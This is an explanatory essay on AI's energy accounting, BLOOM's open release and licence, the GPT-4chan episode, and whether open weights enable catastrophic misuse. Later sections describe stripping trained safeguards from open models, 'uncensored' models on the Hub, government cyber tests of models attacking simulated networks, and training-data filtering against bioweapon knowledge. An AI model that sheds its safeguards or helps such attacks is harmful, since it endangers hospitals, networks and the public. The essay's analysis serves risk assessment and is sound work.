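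One widely repeated estimate is that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. In 2023 the chairman of Google's parent company told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times more than a search. A researcher then multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten, though nobody had measured ChatGPT's energy use. Of 100 news articles that Luccioni and her co-authors examined, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, and only 5 called for caution or more transparency.

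The same paper is equally critical of a claim popular in the industry, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10 per cent. The figure comes from the Boston Consulting Group, which based it on experience with clients and did not publish a calculation extrapolating from those projects to the whole world.

### Comparing company figures

In 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 Wh and emitted 0.03 grams of CO2e, according to Brainpool, an AI firm that has collected such estimates. OpenAI had published no per-query figure for any model in the GPT-5 series. The available figures depend heavily on what each one counts.

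| Estimate | Wh per query | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM on rented chips, 2022 | 4 | All the machine's chips and memory, mostly waiting for requests |
| SmolLM3-3B, reasoning, 2025 | 12.8 | GPU only, one query at a time |
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 | A commercial service; no training, images or video |
| GPT-5, outside estimate | about 18 | A medium-length answer from a model of undisclosed size |

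SmolLM3 is tiny, yet it used about 50 times as much energy per query in its reasoning test as Google's median prompt. Google processes many users' prompts at once on chips it designed for the purpose, and most of those prompts probably need little or no reasoning. The median also doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding queries use. If nine queries in ten take 0.24 Wh and the tenth takes 18 Wh, the median is 0.24 Wh but the average is about 2 Wh.

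Google's carbon figure also depends on an accounting choice. Under the market-based method, a company can subtract the clean electricity it has bought through contracts and certificates, even if its data centre draws on a grid that burns gas. The location-based method uses the carbon intensity of that grid, and would roughly triple Google's figure to 0.09 grams. Luccioni and her co-authors want to make location-based reporting compulsory, because certificates let companies understate the emissions their AI causes. Investors in new wind farms may prefer the market-based method, since it rewards companies that pay for such projects, but companies could publish both figures at almost no expense.

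In 2025 the French AI company Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its model Large 2. The analysis covered more than Google's figure because it included training and the manufacture of hardware. The Transparency Index still listed both companies among those that disclose nothing. Google scored zero despite publishing an energy figure because that figure covers the use of a product, while the index covers the impact of building a model.

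### Rebound effects

Google also reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, and the carbon 44-fold (*The environmental impact of ICT*, 2026). Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that such gains may not solve AI's energy and carbon problem, because of a pattern the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed in the 1860s. Steam engines were using less coal for the same work, which made coal power cheaper, so people found more uses for it and total coal consumption rose.

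If each AI prompt takes a thirty-third of the energy it did before, total energy use falls unless people send more than 33 times as many prompts or switch to more demanding ones. Such a switch is plausible, and a single reasoning query can cancel a 33-fold saving. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) predicts that developers will use further efficiency gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes companies as already using operational improvements to expand what their models can do instead of to save energy.

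Luccioni and her co-writers note that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though each generation is more efficient. Google's emissions rose 48 per cent between 2019 and its 2024 report, mainly because of its data centres. But efficiency and consumption can rise together without one causing the other. Chatbots became popular because they were useful, and companies might have bought just as many chips without the efficiency gains, in which case total energy use would be higher. To show a rebound, in which greater efficiency leads to greater consumption, researchers would need to know how demand responds to price. *Expert Assessment* (2025) nonetheless calls rebound one of the best-supported ways in which AI harms the environment.

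The rebound paper accepts that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies, and recalls that similar forecasts about the internet around 2000 proved wrong because data centres became much more efficient. Its stronger point is that AI's largest environmental effects may occur outside data centres, where benchmarks of energy per query don't measure them. For example, Microsoft employees estimated that one contract to help Exxon Mobil pump 50,000 more barrels of oil a day could add over six times as much carbon as Microsoft planned to remove that year.

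### One person's use and the world's

Google's figures support some critics' view that individuals have no reason to worry about the energy their chatbots use. Someone who sends 50 median prompts a day for a year uses about 4.4 kWh, enough to charge a phone 200 times. By the location-based method, this emits 1.6 kilograms of CO2e, as much as driving an average American petrol car for about four miles.

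The conclusion holds for short text answers but not for every use. The same 50 queries a day would use 329 kWh a year at 18 Wh each, enough to noticeably raise a household electricity bill.

A study that Luccioni and her co-authors cite favours AI even more. It found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon than a human writer per page of text. The study acknowledges that this comparison leaves out lost jobs and rebound effects. The writer's emissions from food and home heating also continue whether or not AI writes the page.

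AI Energy Score cites an estimate of 100 terawatt-hours (100 billion kWh) for AI's total electricity use worldwide in 2025, and a worst-case forecast of 1,370 by 2035. In the United States, data centres of all kinds used 4.4 per cent of electricity in 2023 and may use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. The common reference for 2026 is a forecast by the International Energy Agency, which expected data centres' consumption, then about 2 per cent of the world's electricity, to more than double by that year and overtake Canada's. AI's share is uncertain because companies do not report it separately. DIGIT, a technology news site, cites the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao, who thought AI's share of data-centre electricity might grow from a fifth to nearly half by the end of 2025. The same article repeats the tenfold comparison with a Google search.

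At 0.24 Wh per prompt, a worldwide total of 100 terawatt-hours a year would power about 140 prompts a day for every person on Earth. Most of the electricity must therefore go to other uses, such as training, image and video generation, long reasoning, advertising and recommendation systems, or software that queries models automatically. Telling individuals to write fewer prompts would barely reduce the total. Energy use and emissions depend mainly on decisions by the companies that train the models, put them into products and choose where to build data centres.

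The technology policy analyst Daniel Castro, whom Luccioni and her co-writers quote, sees no reason to single out AI from other uses of energy, such as "watching television, microwaving popcorn". A carbon tax would treat them all alike and let people decide what is worth the price. The rebound paper's reply is that energy markets have not protected the environment so far, and that governments may reasonably favour some uses over others, for instance by promoting AI for sustainable development ahead of AI for personalised advertising. Where there is no carbon tax, Castro's position in effect leaves the damage unpriced, but that is a reason to regulate electricity use in general rather than AI in particular.

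### Whether a measured harm deserves priority

Luccioni argues for putting measurable harms first in her interviews and TED talk, not in her papers on energy. Measurable harms are easier to regulate. A regulator can order a company to halve the energy its model uses per query and measure the result a year later, but cannot measure whether the company has halved the chance of human extinction.

However, a meter measures only electricity use, not the harm that results. Converting kilowatt-hours to tonnes of CO2e requires choosing what to include and which carbon intensity to use, and for BLOOM these choices produced figures from 25 to 220 tonnes. Estimating deaths or lost harvests from those tonnes then requires models of the climate and of how societies adapt. Scientists agree that climate damage is real and serious, while there is no such agreement about extinction by AI, but they can only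 estimate how much damage one industry's emissions cause.

Luccioni's own work shows that favouring what is measurable can also mislead. The rebound paper criticises a narrow focus on direct emissions because the indirect effects, though uncertain and hard to quantify, may be larger. If researchers should not ignore the Exxon contract merely because CodeCarbon cannot record it, the same applies to a possible catastrophe that nobody can measure. To ignore it, they would need a further reason, such as a good argument that it is extremely unlikely.

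AI's carbon emissions and the risk of extinction from AI can be ranked by expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. If gas-fired power stations supplied all of AI's 100 terawatt-hours a year, they would emit about 40 million tonnes of CO2e, roughly a thousandth of the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions. If, purely for illustration, each year of AI's emissions eventually killed 10,000 people, expected deaths would be equal at a 1 in 800,000 yearly chance of extinction, which would kill 8 billion. At any higher chance, extinction would rank first on this measure. If the emissions killed a hundred times as many people, the threshold would be 1 in 8,000.

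This result alone should not persuade a sceptic, because the same calculation would put any imagined catastrophe ahead of any real harm if someone claimed its probability was above the threshold. Better energy measurements would not settle the disagreement either, because they could not move the threshold enough to sway someone who accepts the survey figure of 5 per cent or someone who puts the chance at zero.

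Measurability matters more when a funder is deciding how to spend the next million dollars. If a campaign for efficiency rules cut AI's emissions by 1 per cent, it would save 100 lives a year on the assumption above. Research on controlling advanced AI would save as many on average if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 80 million. That reduction is very small, but no experiment could detect it, so the researchers could not tell whether they were succeeding, wasting the money or making matters worse. A funder who wants reliable results therefore has a reason to prefer the campaign, while one who is willing to fail most of the time for a small chance of preventing the worst outcome has a reason to prefer the research.

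Some people will reject the common scale altogether because it adds up deaths without accounting for who causes them, who profits and who agreed to the risk. Families near a new gas-fired power station are harmed for the sake of a service they may never use. They have a complaint against the station's owner whatever the odds of extinction, and they don't have to show that their problem is the most important one in the world.

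The case for disclosing energy use is therefore sound without the claim to priority, and people who fear extinction from AI have their own reason to support it. Dividing BLOOM's 433,196 kWh by 0.4 kilowatts per chip gives the number of chip-hours its training took. An outsider who knows that number and the type of chip can estimate how much computation went into a model, which is a rough guide to its abilities. The Transparency Index found that companies conceal the amount of computation most for the models that use the most.

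## What openness means in practice, from BLOOM to gated releases

Publishing a model is harder to undo than publishing an energy figure, because other people will keep their copies of the model. Hugging Face's researchers argue for open release, but they treat it as a series of choices about which parts to release, to whom and on what terms. Many of them first faced those choices together while building BLOOM.

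### BigScience and its charter

The BigScience workshop ran from 2021 to 2022. It began when GENCI, a French public body that funds supercomputers, granted it computing time on one called Jean Zay. Hugging Face and language researchers in France started the project, then opened it to others. According to *BLOOM*, more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered, and hundreds contributed directly. They included linguists, lawyers, philosophers and anthropologists as well as programmers, and they divided the work among 30 groups. Before BigScience, the research collective EleutherAI was the only non-corporate organisation outside China developing large language models.

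BigScience's members agreed on an ethical charter to guide their decisions. They started from value pluralism, which Mitchell later accused AI companies of failing to understand. They also borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different parties coexist. Members who disagreed with any of the values could object. The charter treats inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility as ends in themselves, and other values as replaceable means to them. For instance, working in many languages is a means to diversity.

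In its charter, BigScience promised to release its model openly while "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model". The charter does not specify how much risk would be too much, so the members had to work that out when they handled the data and wrote the licence.

### What BigScience released and what it held back

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters. BigScience trained it on 1.61 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. English made up about 30 per cent of the text, while Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, had only about 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novella.

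A collection of this size contains text by and about people who never agreed to its use. BigScience asked some providers for permission, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept the sources separate until late in the process so that it could handle each one individually. But 38 per cent of the text came from a general crawl of the web, where asking everyone was impossible. The team used automatic pattern matching to remove personal details such as social security numbers from that part, though this method can miss some. It also designed an international organisation to govern such data, but did not have time to establish it fully.

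Anyone could download BLOOM's weights and code, but only 223 of the 498 datasets. BigScience withheld the rest because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians, though researchers could apply to study the whole collection. A rule of unconditional openness would have required BigScience to break those agreements.

### The BLOOM licence, clause by clause

BigScience released the code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and wrote a new Responsible AI License (RAIL) for BLOOM. AboutCode's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* reproduces the full text, dated May 2022. Anyone may copy, alter and distribute the model permanently and free of charge. People who pass it on must include the licence, mark the files they changed, keep the copyright notices and bind their own users to the same restrictions. The restrictions also cover derivatives, including new models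 trained on BLOOM's outputs to behave similarly.

BigScience claims no rights in the text users generate, but holds them accountable for it. It offers no warranty and accepts almost no liability. Anyone who sues over patents in the model loses the patent rights the licence gave them. BigScience also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, though this has little practical effect once someone has the weights on a private machine.

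An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. The examples below are invented.

| Forbidden use | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Breaking any applicable law | Writing fraudulent invoices |
| 2. Exploiting or harming minors | Writing messages to groom a child |
| 3. Spreading verifiably false information to harm others | Reporting that a rival's medicine is poisonous |
| 4. Producing personal information that can be used to harm someone | Compiling journalists' home addresses |
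| 5. Producing or spreading text without disclosing that a machine wrote it | Running an unlabelled chatbot on a forum |
| 6. Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | Sending a colleague abusive messages |
| 7. Impersonating others | Writing letters in a real person's name |
| 8. Fully automated decisions that damage legal rights or create binding obligations | Refusing a benefit claim without human review |
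| 9. Discriminating against or harming people because of social behaviour or predicted personality | Scoring tenants by their online posts |
| 10. Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort behaviour harmfully | Pressing confused elderly people to gamble |
| 11. Discriminating by legally protected characteristics | Ranking job applicants by religion |
| 12. Giving medical advice or interpreting medical results | Explaining a blood test to a patient |
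| 13. Producing information for justice, policing, immigration or asylum processes | Predicting who will commit fraud |

Some of these clauses repeat laws that already exist almost everywhere, while others would stop useful work. A charity that used BLOOM to help refugees prepare asylum claims would arguably violate the last one. The first clause covers every applicable law, good or bad, so a dissident who used BLOOM to write banned criticism of a government would also violate the licence.

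Jernite, writing as yjernite, invited comments on the licence in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. One user replied with a "serious concern" about the fifth clause. The clause applies "in any context", so even a shopkeeper who translates a menu with BLOOM has to label the result.

### Whether such a licence is open, and whether anyone can enforce it

Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, an open-source licence may not exclude particular fields of use. The BLOOM licence excludes several, and AboutCode files it under "Proprietary Free". Supporters of such licences use "open" differently. In BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a related licence for models that write code, the word means that people can obtain, reuse and redistribute the model without paying royalties. Although this definition is clear, a company whose lawyers approve only standard open-source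 licences still has to examine each of these licences separately.

The licence spread well beyond BLOOM. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a version for other models needed no critical changes. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, including Jernite, counted about 40,000 repositories under responsible AI licences by the end of 2023. They argued for standard wording because a growing variety of clauses could confuse users, but accepted that fields such as medicine might need their own clauses.

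Enforcement is the weaker point. If a landlord downloads BLOOM and scores tenants with it on a private server, the tenants are unlikely to learn which model the landlord used, and BigScience has no way to observe the use. Even if someone found out, the licensor would have to pay for a lawsuit, and the licensor is "the participants of BigScience", a dispersed group of volunteers. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) calls for tools to check whether users comply with such clauses. The licence is likely to restrain a large company that fears a scandal, but not someone who intends to harass people.

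### Solaiman's gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the choice between open and closed with a scale of six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement and selected results | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time, while the developer studies the risks | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
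| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | Access for their own software, sometimes with the option to adapt the model | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT |
| Fully open | All components, including training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

When a system is released more openly, more people can audit it and fewer companies control it, but developers lose the ability to monitor users or cut them off. Solaiman does not recommend one level of openness for every model. She classifies BLOOM as fully open, which is generous, since more than half of its datasets were not freely available.

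Access can change in ways the developer did not plan. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later. Developers can also gate a model, or choose who may use it, at the hosted, API or downloadable level. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloadable models, because an approved user can pass on the file, but she still thinks it useful as an obstacle. She also calls licences difficult to enforce once people can download a model.

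A later paper, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), distinguished release from access. Meta had published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running it required at least eight H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 without the servers. Anthropic had not published the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but anyone with an account could send it a million tokens for $3. For a small charity, the closed model was easier to use, though it could not inspect the model or keep using it if Anthropic withdrew it. Jernite was a co-author, as was Hendrycks, whose organisation had published the extinction statement. The paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every part of it.

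### Gating, removal and opting out

The Hub gives developers some of these choices by letting them require visitors to accept conditions or share contact details before downloading a model. Hugging Face's staff can disable a model's in-browser demo, restrict downloads, or remove the model under the company's content policy. Each model also has a public discussion page where users can object.

BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow launched in 2022, applied the same thinking to training data. Its members collected publicly available code in a dataset called The Stack. Programmers can enter their username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack?" to see whether the dataset includes their work, and ask BigCode to remove it. People who download The Stack agree to update their copies when BigCode publishes a new version, so that removed code is deleted from those copies too.

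The Stack's opt-out gives programmers more control than most AI developers offer, but they have to request removal themselves. Someone who has never heard of The Stack cannot opt out, and removing code from the dataset does not remove its influence on models already trained on it. Asking for permission first would solve both problems but make the dataset much smaller.

### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher with a popular YouTube channel, tested these ideas before the gating tool was ready. He had adapted GPT-J to imitate a 4chan message board where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist remarks. Bots running his model then wrote more than 30,000 posts there in a few days without telling readers they were machines. According to The Gradient, an online AI magazine, Kilcher uploaded the model to the Hub with a model card that warned of hate speech and strongly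 recommended against using it in the real world without strict limits.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, alerted Mitchell on Twitter. In *Decision to Post*, a thread on the model's discussion page, KCramer held Kilcher responsible for what the bots had written. Oakden-Rayner argued there that no ethics board would have approved the experiment, and proposed that researchers apply for access, as they do for sensitive medical data. Kilcher asked what concrete harm people could cause with the model that they could not already cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J. His question was about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools.

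Delangue replied for the company three days after the upload. He called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said that after much internal debate Hugging Face would keep the model on two conditions. The model card and video had to warn clearly about its problems, and the box for trying it in a browser had to stay off. He gave several reasons for keeping it:

- Researchers could see what a model trained on such material would do and compare it with GPT-3.
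- It would draw attention to the limits and risks of such models.
- It had outscored GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, which suggested a flaw in the test.
- It could help researchers study parts of the web that other models had already learned from.

The TruthfulQA argument for releasing GPT-4chan was weak. The Gradient pointed out that all the models did worse than random guessing on the test's multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4chan may have scored higher only because its guesses were more random. The other arguments justified giving the model to researchers, not to everyone. Users also objected that the browser box was less dangerous than the weights, because a person can type only one request at a time, while someone with the weights can automate thousands of posts. They asked Hugging Face to block downloads until it could restrict them.

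Hugging Face then rushed out its gating feature and applied it to the model. It soon disabled access altogether and posted a notice that using the model to generate harmful content on sites that prohibit bots was misuse. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one user had posted links in the same discussion to copies hosted elsewhere. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face employee, said that Kilcher had contacted the company before the release and that the company should probably have asked him to wait.

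The company tried three levels of access within days, each more restrictive than the last. Kilcher was right that a determined programmer could have built something similar, but his release saved others the work. Asking him to wait would have been the company's most effective option, because it was the only one that came before the first download.

### Practice in 2026

Most developers are now much less open than BigScience was. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, including Solaiman, Jernite and Ghosh, studied downloads from the Hub between June 2020 and August 2025. The table gives shares of downloads, not of models.

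| Models downloaded | Up to 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 43.1% |
| No licence documented | 17.3% | 31.2% |
| Gated | 0% | 3.6% |

In 2025, for the first time, people downloaded more models without open training data than with it. Open training data looks even rarer across all models, most of which hardly anyone uses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found training datasets named in the metadata of only 7.1 per cent of 1.9 million models, though some developers may name them elsewhere.

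Licences vary, but those that restrict use remain a minority. Laufer and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of models that report a licence have a permissive one, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* reports that 12.1 per cent of models have responsible AI licences. The label on a model's page is often the only indication of its licence terms, since 93 per cent of the 6,664 models in the *Permissive-Washing* audit had no licence file.

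Developers publish the weights, which they cannot control afterwards, and withhold the training data that outsiders need for audits. These choices fit commercial interests better than they fit Solaiman's reasoning about risk. Some developers have good reasons to withhold data, such as privacy, but BigScience showed that a developer can publish part of a dataset and let researchers apply for access to the rest.

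Hugging Face's moderation has also been inconsistent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the company took down models imitating the Chinese president's voice, partly because it prohibits impersonation without consent, but left similar models of President Biden online. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users moved more than 5,000 models of real people to the Hub after the image-model site Civitai banned such models in 2025 under pressure from payment processors.

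In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on the Hub would undress a woman when plainly asked. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation, a figure evidently drawn from a larger sample. ABC Color's *Hugging Face bajo la lupa* (2026) adds that the victims could include minors. The BLOOM licence already forbade harming minors and harassing people in 2022, but it does not bind people who use other models.

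The same month, the Hub hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which indicate that someone had removed their safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that the company had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many of the others remained. A tag does not prove that a model is dangerous, and some people remove safeguards for research or because a model refuses harmless requests.

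One employee spending five minutes on each could review all 6,500 models by hand in about 14 working weeks. It is harder to decide which of them the content policy forbids and to apply that decision to every similar model, including copies that users reupload under another name.

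## Whether open weights make catastrophic misuse more likely

The uncensored models on the Hub become more worrying as open models become more capable. A model without safeguards is a nuisance if it can only write insults, but people could die if it can break into a hospital's network or help an amateur produce a dangerous virus.

### The case against release

People who oppose publishing the weights of the most capable models usually rely on four premises:

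1. A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back.
2. Users can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.
3. Nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own machines.
4. Open models are becoming more capable, and will at some point enable attacks that kill many people or cripple essential services.

If all four are true, somebody will eventually publish a model that gives malicious users a dangerous ability, and nobody will be able to withdraw it.

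Few people dispute the first three. Solaiman, too, counts the loss of control over users as a drawback of openness. Some open models have few safeguards to remove anyway. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

The fourth premise needs more evidence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, then the best open model at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. It also attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There it got about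 as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models tested in 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind closed ones. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test doesn't show how a model would fare against an alert security team.

CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to a closed model four months older. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, based on the newer GLM-5.3, that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in general AI abilities at four months, as of May.

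The lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models some time to find and fix flaws before attackers get an open model of similar ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If the lag stayed at six or seven months, open models would match them by about November, though AISI warned that its results could not predict this.

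### Hugging Face's answer

When the American government asked about the risks of open weights, Hugging Face (2024) argued that outsiders cannot check a model properly without its weights, because the developer may change a hosted model while they are testing it.

The need for researchers to find faults is a good argument for giving them the weights, but a weaker one for giving the weights to everybody. If a researcher finds that a closed model helps people write viruses, the developer can correct the only copy in use. If she finds the same fault in an open model, honest users may install a corrected version, but criminals may keep the old one because it still helps them write viruses. Hugging Face itself pointed to gated access as a way to reach many kinds of researchers.

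It also argued that open models help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records or security details to a supplier, and can replace it when someone discovers a weakness. Hugging Face later used an open model in its own investigation of the July 2026 intrusion.

The company also warned against relying on a few suppliers. If thousands of organisations build on the same closed model, one fault can affect all of them at once. Open models may reduce this danger because people can adapt them in different ways, but if everyone adapts the same popular open model, they may all inherit its faults.

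Hugging Face argued that open weights often add little risk. Hostile governments can build their own models, and closed models are enough for many criminals. Open weights increase the risk mainly when an attacker needs to adapt the model in ways a hosted service does not allow, malicious requests are easy to recognise, and the service's safeguards withstand simple attempts to evade them.

### How to assess marginal risk

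*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which has Jernite among its 25 co-authors, turned this last argument into a method. Under its definition of marginal risk, open models can be compared with closed models or another relevant alternative, as well as with older technology. The paper assesses each kind of misuse in six steps, which it illustrates with automated searches for software flaws.

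| Step | Question | Answer in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states could search software for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Attackers need only one flaw, and already have automatic search tools |
| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Several layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws |
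| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers using them successfully for this purpose |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, they can use the same models and have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What must remain true? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and the balance with attackers does not change dramatically |

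Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but high for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let users make such images of a specific person, many of the models run on an ordinary laptop, and victims have few effective defences.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. The incomplete studies had not established on their own how much open models added to the risks, but these gaps do not show that the risks were small.

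### Why the 2024 verdict needs revising

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attackers were paying less, largely because they could combine widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", which sell unauthorised access to closed models.

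The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each kind of model, so its report does not establish how many attacks would have happened without open weights. Some criminals who lost access to an open model would go to a reseller. But open models can be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long attempt on the simulated company network cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

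The agency also said that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their software was noisy and easy to detect, and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This makes the attacks less alarming but does not make the marginal risk low. If 10,000 companies have each left a password exposed online, a hacker who needs a day to find each one will find a few hundred in a year. A program that needs a minute for each will find them all in a week.

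Defenders have gained from AI too. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update by November, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Martin added that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

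However, David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker's program can keep trying after it fails, but a defender's program can do serious damage by mistake, for example by wrongly shutting down a hospital's network.

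Security fixes can also help attackers, because developers of open-source software often publish a fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to produce working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Faster updates would shorten the danger period, but only for people who install them.

The 2024 verdict was based partly on a lack of successful attacks with open models and on a stable balance between attackers and defenders. That lack of successful attacks no longer holds for cyberattacks in general, and it is doubtful that the balance is stable. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk again, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built.

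### The choice of baseline

Suppose criminals succeed in 2 per cent of their attacks with older tools, 5 per cent with a closed model bought from a reseller, and 6 per cent with a new open model. The open model raises the success rate by four percentage points compared with the older tools and by one compared with the closed model. If another developer released an equally good open model last month, the new one does not raise the rate any further.

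A developer deciding whether to publish one model can reasonably compare it with what people can already download. But a government deciding whether to allow open weights at all needs to know what would happen without any of them, since its decision affects every developer.

Using the latest open model as the baseline can also hide a large increase in danger. If ten developers in turn publish models that each raise attackers' success rate by half a percentage point, each can truthfully call the marginal risk small, though the rate has risen by five points. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem by using the risks and defences that exist without open models as their baseline. Kilcher used earlier open models as the baseline when he defended GPT-4chan by asking what it added to GPT-2 and GPT-J.

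The marginal risk of an open model also depends on the safeguards of closed models. If developers improve those safeguards so that only 3 per cent of attacks succeed, the open model's marginal risk rises from one percentage point to three, even though the open model has not changed.

### Safeguards that come before training

The argument that openness helps defenders is weaker in biology than in computing. A software company can patch millions of devices overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people planning a biological attack no significant advantage over the internet. They also noted that information may not be the main obstacle to such an attack. Those studies tested older models, however, and in 2025 Anthropic said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 could significantly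 help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford tried to prevent models from learning dangerous biology by filtering their training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main collection. In another, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The two-stage filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

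On one version of a test about biological threats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly undid the other safeguard in the study but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

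Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves much less knowledge to recover than training a model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in the model. This partly answers the second premise of the case against release. It also supports Hugging Face's 2024 recommendation to select training data carefully as a form of "safety by design". Filtering does not require secrecy, because a developer can publish the filtered dataset along with the weights.

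However, O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Combining filtering with another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination they tried withstood every attack. They add that when the information is easy to look up, people could use it without the model, so the model may give them little extra help. Their tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one, and their models were far smaller than the leading open models of 2026. They also tried training models on false biology, which worked no better than filtering alone.

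Filtering would probably be harder to apply to hacking. BigCode removed known malware from the training data for StarCoder 2, its code-writing model, but a model that can repair flaws in programs may also be able to exploit them. Removing the skill behind both would make the model worse at legitimate work. Filtering is more promising for rare knowledge that few legitimate users need, but it doesn't affect models that developers have already published.

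### What rejecting extinction risk contributes

People who see no chance that AI will cause human extinction still have reasons to oppose some open releases. Criminals might use the models to shut down hospitals, and people might use them to make fake sexual images of others. Rejecting extinction risk removes the largest possible harm of open weights but leaves the others, so it cannot justify open release by itself.

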